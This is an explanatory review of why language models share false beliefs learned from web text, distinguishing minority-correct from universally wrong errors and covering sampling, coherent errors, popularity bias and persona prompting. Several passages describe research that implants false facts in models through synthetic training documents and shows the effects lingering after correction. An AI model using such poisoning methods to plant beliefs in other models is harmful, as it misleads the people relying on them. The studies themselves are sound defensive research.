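# Minority-correct and universally wrong beliefs in language models trained on web text

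## Two kinds of error that models can share

A language model is a computer program trained to predict text, and most of its information about the world comes from its training text. When a mistake is widespread in that text, models trained on similar text tend to repeat it, including models used to check one another.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying things, writing and running code, or operating equipment. An advisor is a second AI system that the agent consults or that reviews the agent's plans. Suppose an agent runs a chemical warehouse and is about to let a tank of solvent warm to 60 °C because it falsely believes that the solvent is stable at that temperature. The advisor learned from the same handbooks, papers and forum posts as the agent. When could the advisor recognize that the belief is false?

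Most of those texts might call 60 °C safe while a few safety bulletins give the true limit of 45 °C. In that case the advisor has been trained on the right answer, and a well-chosen question might elicit it. If no text gives the true limit, the advisor can't recall it and would have to work it out, detect an inconsistency, or ask for a test. A method that helps in one case can therefore be useless in the other.

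### What a model takes from its corpus

The pretraining corpus is the body of text, mostly from the web, on which developers first train a model. Few developers publish theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI published the one for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. The corpus differs greatly from the web itself because the team removed near-duplicates, dropped non-English PDFs, raised the share of science and software pages, and repeated the web pages that a quality classifier rated highest, up to seven times.

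During pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the penalty smaller. The penalty is 0.69 if that token got probability 0.5, and 4.6 if it got 0.01. It does not depend on whether the text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as estimating the distribution of text in the corpus. It lists "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of error, because large corpora contain many factual mistakes that the model may reproduce.

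Developers then train the model further on much less material, such as worked examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with checkable results. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts this later training at 45 billion tokens, under one percent of the pretraining total. It turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. It also reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, as Kalai and colleagues note. Presumably it corrects an error only where whoever writes or grades the examples knows the right answer, since graders who share the error will reward it.

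Saying that a model "believes" something is shorthand that needs some defence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a pragmatic view, derived from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such predictions work. They took 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments) and gave each model 16 different requests about every case. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a degree of belief, expressed as a single number, from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered replies correctly roughly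 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models did much worse.

So it is reasonable to use the word "belief", with a reservation. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change while it reasons, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* stresses that they depend on context far more than human beliefs do. "The model believes X" therefore means that X predicts its answers and actions under ordinary prompts, though other prompts may produce different ones. The philosophical paper *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that truth is the standard beliefs have to meet, so a belief can be wrong however many people hold it.

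### A number that separates the two classes

Take a question, count the texts in the corpus that answer it (repeats included), and let *r* be the share that answer it correctly:

*r* = texts that give the correct answer ÷ texts that give any answer

A false belief is minority-correct when *r* is above zero but a false answer is the most common one. It is universally wrong when *r* is zero, meaning that some texts answer the question and all of them get it wrong.

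The belief that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis is an everyday example of a minority-correct belief. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, on popular misconceptions, and GPT-3 repeated this one. The correction is easy to find in print, so *r* is above zero in any large web corpus. We are assuming that the false answer is more common than the correction, though GPT-3's reply is consistent with this.

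Under this definition, a correct answer can appear in fewer than half the texts without being a minority answer. If 40 percent of texts are right and the other 60 percent divide evenly among three mistakes, the correct answer is still the most common one, and the question falls in neither class. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) warns that the same arithmetic can mislead experimenters. If half the texts are right and the errors take *N* equally common forms, a model that merely copies frequencies gives the correct answer probability 0.5 and each error only 0.5/*N*, so it appears to prefer the truth.

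A question that no text answers has no *r*. Models guess at such questions, and their guesses vary. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, gave three different wrong dates. This is a different failure from repeating what everybody wrote, and two models that guess at random will seldom give the same wrong date.

*r* is not a property of a source either. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) treat the corpus as the output of many sources, some mostly truthful and some mostly not, and assume that none is right about everything. A health agency that is right about vaccines may repeat an error about something else. They define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most domain experts agree on. This definition is sensible for studying misconceptions, but it would count a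 universally wrong belief as true if the experts shared it. Tests like TruthfulQA, in which Lin and colleagues attached a supporting source to every question, have a similar limitation. They can measure how models handle minority-correct beliefs, but they contain no universally wrong ones unless their makers share the error and have marked it as the right answer.

Finally, *r* depends on the corpus. If a filter removes the one obscure page that corrects an error, a belief that is minority-correct on the web becomes universally wrong in the model's training data.

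### In the corpus, learned, and said

Saying that a model "knows" the right answer when *r* is above zero treats three separate conditions as one. The correct text has to be in the corpus. The model has to have learned it, which may not happen if the text is one page among billions. Some prompt or method also has to elicit it, because a model that has learned the correction about knuckles may still give the popular answer to a plain question.

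These failures look alike from outside. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is public record. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. These answers don't reveal whether the true title was missing from a model's corpus, was there but left no trace, or was learned but passed over for something that sounded more typical. Lin and colleagues conceded in 2021 that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model really "knows" an answer that it could give under other conditions.

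If a model gives the correct answer under even one prompt, reliably enough to rule out luck, then it has learned the answer or can work it out. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model that fails under a hundred prompts might still succeed under another.

### What could expose a universal error

When a belief is universally wrong, the corpus contains no correct sentence for the advisor to recall. It may still contain evidence against the error, and universal errors fall into three groups based on the kind of evidence.

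Some errors conflict with other text in the corpus. Suppose every handbook lists 60 °C as safe for the solvent, but an accident report describes a tank of it decomposing at 52 °C. The report never states a limit, so it does not count towards *r*. A reader who compared it with the handbooks would see that something was wrong but would not know the correct limit.

Calculation or inference can refute other shared errors, because the correct answer follows from facts or evidence in the corpus even though no text states it. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 decimal places of pi, which were wrong from the 528th place on. Textbooks contained methods for computing the correct digits, but the mistake went uncorrected until D. F. Ferguson recomputed pi in the 1940s.

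How much such inference can settle depends on the model. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. Kalai and colleagues place problems such as decrypting a coded message at the other extreme, because the answer is fixed but finding it may take more computing than is feasible. The group of errors that a model could refute by thinking therefore grows as models improve.

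Only a new observation could expose the remaining errors. Suppose the solvent reacts slowly with a new alloy used to line tanks, and nobody has yet stored the solvent in such a tank for long. No text contradicts the handbooks, and no published constant predicts the reaction. An advisor could at best point out that nobody has run the test.

### Why *r* = 0 is hard to establish

One correct text is enough to show that *r* is above zero, but nobody can show that it is zero without searching every text and trusting the search.

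One tool for this is OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), built for an earlier generation of Olmo models. It compares a model's answer with 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in a few seconds, but finds only passages that match word for word. A matching page may quote a claim in order to refute it, and Liu and colleagues caution against reading a match as support for what the model said.

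Exact search misses small changes in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the phrase "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. The paper's search tool allows for substituted, added and missing words, so it would find both. It cannot match "U.S." with "United States", because it compares meanings one word at a time. It would also miss a correction worded entirely differently.

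Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for programming problems that match known test problems in content but not in wording, then ran the filters that developers use to remove such overlaps. No single filter caught more than 6.5 percent of the pairs. Factual claims may be easier or harder to find than programming problems, but this result is reason for caution about any search for reworded claims in training data.

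The search for pairs used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings land close together. It took two days on eight graphics processors and covered all of the later training data but only 1 percent of the pretraining data. Finding no correction in a 1 percent sample proves little. If a correction occurs *k* times in the corpus, and each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of landing in the sample, the sample misses all of them with probability 0.99^*k*, which is 37 percent for a hundred copies and about 5 percent for three hundred. Searching all of the roughly 24 terabytes of pretraining text would take the same eight processors about half a year. A large laboratory could do that, but it would still need a second model to identify which near matches answer the question.

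Other languages add to the problem. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) points out that web corpora can overlap with test material through translations as well as paraphrases. A correction published only in Polish or Korean also counts towards *r*.

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most widely used models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on five indicators about their data, covering its size, languages and subject areas, whether any third party has access to it, and whether the description would let someone rebuild it. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, met none of the five. An outsider who calls a belief universally wrong for one of their models is therefore inferring what the training data contains from what has been published generally.

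### Why nobody can list today's cases

Publishing a list of present-day universal errors would make the list out of date. Whoever compiled it would need to know the right answers, and publishing those would put correct text on the web and then in the next corpus. *r* would then be above zero, and the beliefs would be minority-correct at worst. A researcher could keep the corrections private, but then nobody else could check them.

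Researchers therefore work with stand-ins. Some implant false facts, as in *Believe It or Not* (2025), by training a model on synthetic documents written as if a false claim were true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact for some of its models. Others train historical language models only on text written before a chosen date. A third approach is to study beliefs that were overturned after a model's training text was collected. In Olmo 3's corpus, for instance, the Wikipedia text stops in March 2023 and the academic PDFs in December 2024, so the corpus cannot contain a correction that first appeared in 2026.

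None of these fully reproduces a false belief that everyone still holds. An implanted fact is usually added to a model whose training corpus already contains the truth. With historical models and overturned beliefs, the experimenters know the answer and have to keep it out of the training text and the prompts. Testing on overturned beliefs also introduces a selection effect, because the errors that remain may be harder to overturn.

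## How training turns conflicting text into one default answer

When texts disagree, a model can lower its pretraining penalty only by giving each answer a probability close to the share of texts that contain it. The default answer a user gets to a plain question then depends on how the finished system uses those probabilities to choose an answer.

### Why prediction reproduces proportions

Suppose 100 texts state the solvent's safe limit, 70 of them as 60 °C and 30 as the true 45 °C, and that the wording before the number is the same in all of them. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to 45 °C. It pays −log *q* on 30 texts and −log(1 − *q*) on the other 70, so its average penalty is

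L(*q*) = −0.3 log *q* − 0.7 log(1 − *q*)

The average penalty per text is 0.76 at *q* = 0.1, 0.61 at *q* = 0.3 and 0.69 at *q* = 0.5. It is lowest at exactly *q* = 0.3, where the slope, −0.3/*q* + 0.7/(1 − *q*), equals zero. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 99 percent would have an average penalty of 3.23, about five times the minimum, and further training on these texts would push that probability back towards 30 percent. With more than two answers, the penalty is also lowest when each answer's probability equals its share of the texts.

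Real models come close to this ideal only for facts they have seen often enough. Kalai and colleagues argue that after pretraining, the total probability a model gives to the answers it rates as likely is close to how often those answers occur in the text. But they also derive a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the corpus contains no errors. A correction that appears once may therefore get much less probability than its share of the text.

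The system can then choose an answer by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the answers' probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely answers. At temperature *T*, the system raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to sum to one. At *T* = 0.5 it squares them, so the true limit's probability falls from 30 percent to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16 percent. At temperature zero, the system always takes the most likely answer.

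Now suppose the 70 false texts give four different limits, split 20, 20, 15 and 15. The table shows how often the model would state the true limit.

| Temperature | 70 texts give one false limit | 70 texts give four false limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 42% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

The share of correct texts, *r*, is 0.3 in both columns, but only the first column describes a minority-correct belief. Taking a majority vote over many samples has much the same effect as setting the temperature to zero. If *r* is zero, every entry in the table is zero.

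The correct answer's advantage in the second column can disappear when the wrong answers begin with the same token, because models write one token at a time. If all four false limits started with the digit 6 and the model wrote digit by digit, 6 would have probability 0.7 as the first digit. At temperature zero, the model would write 6 and so give a wrong answer.

Later training also affects whether the user hears about the disagreement. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model tuned to do well on these tests learns to guess, so a user who asks about the solvent is likely to get one temperature, stated without qualification.

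### Scattered errors and coherent errors

In the table, scattering the errors made the truth the most likely answer but did not raise its probability. Konstantin Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* investigated whether training can also give correct answers a higher probability than their share of the training data. The study trained small models from scratch on mathematics in which every error was experimentally controlled.

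Each of the main corpora contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Every problem appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. In the random-error corpus, the wrong solution contained an arbitrary slip, such as 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* = 2*x* + 11. In the coherent-error corpus, the wrong solutions to all problems of one type followed the same false rule. One rule turned *a*(*b* + *c*) into *ab* + *c*, so 3(2*x* + 5) became 6*x* + 5.

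Krestnikov's main measure, the aggregate share, compares the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, twelve per problem on average:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

A model that copied the corpus exactly would give 50 percent probability to the correct solution and 50 percent to the one wrong solution it had seen, however many other errors were possible. Comparing the correct solution with a single error gives a result that does depend on the number of possible errors, because they divide their probability among themselves.

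In a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the correct solution held 59.0 percent against random errors, and 59.4 percent on an independently generated corpus. Counting only the one error in the corpus would have raised the first figure to 77.6 percent and roughly tripled the apparent preference for the truth.

The correct solution had no advantage over coherent errors at any size. Its share ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 percent, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 to the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter strings tend to get higher probability. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result. In half the training text, every "France" was changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and the models assigned the true version a higher probability in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs.

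On 500 test problems, 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors wrote the right answer 52.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.5 percent for those trained with coherent errors.

When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions, the models followed the majority. The smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, gave the false solution a higher probability in 72 percent of pairs with a 40/60 mix of correct and false solutions, and in 90 percent with a 20/80 mix. These figures count only which solution was more likely in each pair, so they are better evidence about the answer at temperature zero than about the proportions in sampling. Random errors did less harm, even when they were a large majority. With four random errors for each correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a share of 36.1 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected from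 copying frequencies.

The result seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error from the problem. In a further experiment, each false answer in the corpus was the true product plus one of ten fixed amounts, determined by one digit of the problem. Models could learn this pattern, and in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters the correct share fell to between 43 and 45 percent, compared with 54 to 57 percent when the errors were unpredictable. Krestnikov doesn't treat the fall as proof that the models came to favour the false system. They may just have been less sure of the arithmetic, and the correct solution still outweighed the particular error used in the corpus.

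Three claims from the first version of the paper did not survive these controls, and Krestnikov withdrew them:

- The preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. When the number of false rules went from one to two, models picked the correct solution over a wrong one in 79 percent of pairs instead of 47, but the aggregate share stayed at 48 percent.
- Models actively favour coherent errors over the truth. The apparent effect came from the length of the solutions.
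- The preference for truth exists at every model size. On the main corpus it appeared only at 86 million parameters, although the measure is biased against smaller models, which waste probability on solutions that never occurred.

The correct solution did beat one coherent false rule, which added the same constant to the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 55.6 percent of comparisons with it. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result, so it is unclear which consistent errors this kind of filtering would miss.

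These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and nearly all the evidence comes from synthetic mathematics, where the right answers follow rules. The solvent's limit is a more arbitrary fact. A model can't derive it from other examples as it can learn to multiply, so the correct limit might have no advantage even over scattered errors. Popular misconceptions seem closer to the coherent condition, since people who repeat them tend to make the same claim and give the same explanation.

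### Popular misconceptions and model size

Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA to test for such misconceptions. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the model's training text makes it likely. As a model gets better at predicting that text, it should make these errors more often and errors of ignorance, such as bad multiplication, less often.

Their results in 2021 fitted this prediction. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, truthfully answered 58 percent of 817 questions about health, law, conspiracy theories and other subjects. A person with internet access truthfully answered 94 percent of a sample of 250. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest replied that you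 would have seven years of bad luck.

Both the scores and the trend need careful interpretation. Lin and colleagues removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, then used that experience to write more that they expected to draw false answers, so the 58 percent figure does not estimate how well GPT-3 answers ordinary questions. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which helped small models, whose answers were less informative. Only 21 percent of the best model's answers were both true and informative.

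The trend with size later reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a post from January 2025, reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lin and colleagues had expected training with goals other than imitating web text to help more than size alone. Such training reduces some copied misconceptions and probably explains much of the reversal.

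Model size may also matter. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that among models with pretraining only, truthfulness tends to fall as reasoning improves below a critical size, while the two improve together above it. Copying the frequencies of answers in the training text would not by itself produce this pattern. Another possible explanation is that later corpora contain the questions and their correct answers, which have been public since 2021.

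High scores on TruthfulQA are hard to interpret. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's authors responded with a version that offers two answers per question. But according to *Judging by the Cover*, a project page hosted by the University of Utah, six surface features can still separate true answers from false ones in the new version, including an answer's length and whether it opens with a negation.

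### Counting the texts behind a misconception

A more direct test is to count the texts on each side and compare the counts with models' answers. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) did this in *Diagnosing our datasets* for 12 disputed medical claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. They searched three open corpora for documents that mention both halves of a claim close together, then had GPT-4o label samples of those documents as supporting or refuting the claim.

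In Dolma, the corpus behind an earlier OLMo model, more texts supported than refuted only three of the 12 claims: that magnets help arthritis (66 percent support), that fluoride causes cancer (61 percent) and that Gerson therapy, an alternative diet treatment, works against cancer (52 percent). The claim that vaccines cause autism had 31 percent support. So a notorious falsehood can be the minority view in a training corpus, and a model that repeats it is not simply following the majority of texts on the subject.

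None of the three models trained on these corpora denied the claims about magnets and fluoride, which is what frequency matching would predict. Over the whole set, however, support in the corpus correlated only weakly with support in the answers (0.28).

The wording of the question probably accounts for some of the mismatch. When Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85 percent of the replies denied it and 10 percent supported it. When they asked how the treatment worked or how the harm occurred, denials fell to 54 percent and support rose to 31 percent. A model matches the proportion of support and denial among texts that begin like its prompt, and people who believe chelation therapy treats cancer presumably write most of the texts that explain how it does.

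### Familiar names

A default answer can also be wrong because the model favours a familiar name, even if few or no texts connect that name with the question. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports that models learning to compare two entities first rely on how frequent each one is in the training data, and only later choose the one that answers the question. When the researchers made all entities equally frequent, the early phase disappeared and the models learned faster. The same phases appeared when OLMo models were pretrained.

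Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested trained models for this habit. They took questions with known answers and measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Each question had two versions. In the "popular trap" version, all three wrong options were more popular than the right one, and in the reverse version all three were less popular. On one question whose answer was Marie de' Medici, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois.

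The clearest evidence comes from the stronger models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 67.3 percent of 874 questions correctly when the alternatives were less popular, and 58.7 percent when they were more popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 64.6 to 55.4 percent. Both versions had the same questions and right answers, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop.

Abdallah and colleagues report that, across 22 smaller open models, about 29 percent of the errors in the trap version were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse version. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of those errors were probably shaky answers that any change of options would have flipped. On one question set, Llama-3-8B scored 45.5 percent in the trap version and 44.9 percent in the reverse version, so about as many of its answers must have gone from wrong to right with popular alternatives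 as from right to wrong. The paper also reports that 99.8 percent of certain errors went to a more popular option, but this is uninformative because every wrong option in that version was more popular.

A further test separated the answers a model can produce from the ones it picks. Five models first answered questions without options and gave 1,529 correct answers in total. When the same questions came with more popular alternatives, the models chose the right option only 52 percent of the time.

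### Texts that repeat a falsehood in order to deny it

The count behind *r* includes debunking articles among the correct texts. But these articles usually repeat the falsehood, and training rewards a model for predicting those words just as it does in an article that asserts them. After "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes", the next word is very likely "arthritis". A model that learns imperfectly might strengthen the link between knuckles and arthritis everywhere, instead of only in the context of "it is a myth".

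*Believe It or Not* tested an extreme version of this. The researchers implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, with and without a notice above every training document warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. For plausible claims, the notice made little or no difference to how far the model adopted the falsehood. A longer notice that pointed out the false passages did no better. The notices reduced adoption only of blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. When the researchers asked models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognized the documents as false.

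One change that did prevent the false belief was training the model on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. After this training, the model did not believe those facts when the instruction was absent. The researchers think the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. Placing the same instruction above ordinary documents only partly prevented the false belief.

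These documents had a warning at the top and then asserted the falsehood at length, whereas a real debunking, such as an article about knuckle cracking, argues against the myth throughout and also gives the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that a label is weak protection, but it is much weaker evidence about full refutations. The medical claims provide weak evidence that refutations help, because the models' answers correlated slightly more strongly with the balance of supporting and refuting documents (0.28) than with the number of supporting documents (−0.20). With only 12 claims, though, both correlations could easily be chance.

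Citing a respected source in a correction may do little to make a model adopt it. *Believe It or Not* found that it made no difference whether synthetic documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. However, *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models favour formally written text when sources conflict.

Correcting a model after it has learned a falsehood can also leave some of the falsehood's effects in place. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents, then asked them about the disputed fact and had them play a card game in which the right move depended on it. Between 95.8 and 100 percent of the direct answers were false. In the game, choices based on the falsehood rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on matching true documents. Later training on the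 truth restored the correct answer but did not undo the change in decisions. An advisor that checked only an agent's stated beliefs would therefore miss the remaining fault in its plans.

Tian and Rizoiu found a similar lingering effect in models trained on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The models still said that people had been arrested for arson, even when they no longer repeated the inflated number of arrests. The misleading wording was enough to cause this, even when the training text gave the number as 24.

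## Recovering a minority answer by changing who the model speaks as

A model's default answer blends what the many writers in its pretraining corpus would write. If only a few of those writers are right about a question, giving them more weight should bring out their answer. Prompts such as "You are an expert chemist" are based on this reasoning. Experiments support part of this reasoning, but in most tests such prompts have improved factual accuracy little or not at all.

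### The mixture formula

A source is a writer or kind of writer whose text is in the corpus and who tends to be right or wrong in a characteristic way. Suppose a model treats a prompt as the opening of a text by some unknown source. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the sources:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(answer | source, prompt)

For each source, the formula multiplies the probability that the source is the one writing by the probability that it would give the answer. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use this formula to describe models that have only been pretrained, except that they treat speakers as a continuous range and so use an integral. *PICLe* (2024) applies the same formula to make a model display a chosen personality.

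Suppose the corpus has two sources on the solvent. General writers have a weight of 0.9 and give the true limit 20 percent of the time. Safety specialists have a weight of 0.1 and give it 90 percent of the time. The model then states the true limit with probability

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

If a prompt raises the specialists' weight to 0.7, the probability becomes

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69

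If there is only one false limit, the model gives the true one at temperature zero once the specialists' weight exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43).

A prompt has to be quite distinctive to shift the weights this far. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds on a source by the prompt's probability in that source's text divided by its probability in other text. Raising the specialists' weight from 0.1 to 0.7 raises their odds from 1:9 to 7:3, a factor of 21, so the prompt would have to be 21 times as probable in specialist text as in general text.

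The probability of a correct answer is a weighted average of the sources' accuracy, so it can't exceed the accuracy of the best source, and giving more weight to a mistaken source lowers it. The prompt "You are an expert chemist" might favour handbook writers, who are wrong about the solvent. If handbook writers give the true limit 5 percent of the time and have a weight of 0.7, while general writers give it 20 percent of the time and have a weight of 0.3, the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 9.5 percent.

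When every source is always wrong, every term in the sum is zero and no weighting helps. Changing the speaker can therefore recover the correct answer when a belief is minority-correct, but a universally wrong belief has no better-informed speaker to change to. Assigning a role might still get a model to reason more carefully about such a belief, but the correct answer would then come from inference rather than from a source.

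### Models can represent who is writing

Reweighting works only if a model distinguishes between its sources. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) used an invented encyclopedia to test whether a model does this. Some of the encyclopedia's writers believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by a single writer without identifying the writer.

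A small network trained on the articles learned to write like individual authors, and about a third of the articles it generated fitted each type of author. A simple classifier could identify the author type with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one type, it wrote as that type 89 percent of the time.

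A GPT-3 model did something similar with people described in a prompt. In one story, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story made Pat a physicist, the model had Pat correctly predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this prediction was wrong.

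Joshi and colleagues used this idea to explain truthfulness in language models. If no writer is right about everything, a model can't become truthful by imitating one writer. But writers who are usually right may have features in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could use these features to group them into a persona, a cluster of similar sources that it can represent internally and speak as. On their account, the model infers a persona from the prompt and answers as that persona would.

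The account implies that the question partly determines whether the answer will be truthful. Joshi and colleagues tested this by giving TruthfulQA's questions to Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions. They trained probes to predict whether its answers would be truthful from its internal activations as it processed each question. The best probe had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms) of about 65 percent, which is better than guessing but too low to rely on. The score rose as the model processed more of the question, and probes beat guessing in five of the six largest topic categories, so the topic alone doesn't explain the result. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probes detect the question's style or a false assumption in it.

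They also trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the other 164, which concerned unrelated facts. Truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent according to an automatic grader, and from 32 to 58 percent according to human graders. Training on false answers cut the automatic score to 10 percent. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia or web-search questions did not help, and a quarter of the truthful examples worked as well as all of them. One would expect these results if the training switched Alpaca to a persona it had already learned.

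Another possible explanation is that Alpaca partly learned to contradict the question. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer. Results on a separate set of 83 misconceptions fit this explanation fairly well. Training on truthful answers raised the score on that set only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 percent. There is therefore stronger evidence that a model can switch to an untruthful persona than to a truthful one.

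### When reliable writers have nothing in common

Joshi and colleagues wanted to find out what kind of corpus produces a truthful persona, so they trained small models from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) and 1 under its false meaning (subtraction). Every equation began with a label for its author, and each author had a fixed probability of using the true meaning of each operator.

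In one version of the corpus, two authors were usually right about every operator and two were usually wrong about every operator. In the other version, each author was right about a different set of operators. Both versions contained correct equations for every operator, but only the first had a group of generally reliable authors. When the corpus had such a group, probes were better at predicting whether a model would answer correctly. Without one, their scores varied widely.

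Another test used authors whose equations included only three of the four operators. When the corpus contained a reliable group, models treated an author who was right about three operators as right about the fourth, and gave the true answer a high probability. Without a reliable group, they gave the false answer a higher probability even for the most truthful of these authors, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator and the models generalized from that author.

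A correct answer can therefore be in the corpus and still be hard to recover by changing who the model speaks as. Suppose the only people who are right about the solvent are a few forum users whose posts look nothing like other reliable text. A prompt that elicits a generally truthful persona will probably not recover their answer.

The same models seem to compute both answers before choosing one. At the equals sign, before a model had written any digits, probes predicted the true result with 92 to 100 percent accuracy and the false result with 79 to 96 percent accuracy, whichever kind of author the equation named. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached only 45 to 48 percent in the comparison for true answers and 24 to 25 percent in the one for false answers. If large models work this way too, a model that repeats a popular error may already represent the correct answer internally.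 Joshi and colleagues left that question for later work, and in their equations the true and false answers were equally easy to compute.

They also point out that when *r* is zero, their hypothesis implies a model could not extend its truthfulness to contexts where its training data contained no truthful statements. They did not test this prediction. In the fourth-operator test, the training data included other authors using that operator correctly, so the models only had to infer which authors to imitate.

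### Formal style and track record

Formal style is one feature that could distinguish a group of reliable writers. Li and Cao measured how much models rely on it by training Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people, in which texts of different styles gave conflicting details. The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9 percent of comparisons, and higher than the social media version in 60.7 percent. It favored correctly spelled text over badly spelled text in 59.5 percent. The preference for newspapers over novels persisted when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel. In Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

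Li and Cao think that models prefer a style if text in that style tends to agree with the rest of the data. In one experiment, the conflicting biographies cited two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, further biographies in a neutral style agreed with one group nine times as often as with the other. The model then favoured that group's claims about other people too, even though the group had no such support for those claims. When the neutral biographies agreed with both groups equally often, the model had almost no preference. Li and Cao used the same method to erase the model's preference for newspapers over novels, and they reversed it when the support favoured the novels nine to one.

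Such a preference could help or hurt a minority answer. Safety bulletins that agree with most other text on most subjects would gain credibility, and some of that credibility would carry over to their minority claim about the solvent. A writer who is right about the solvent but disagrees with most other text about everything else would lose credibility.

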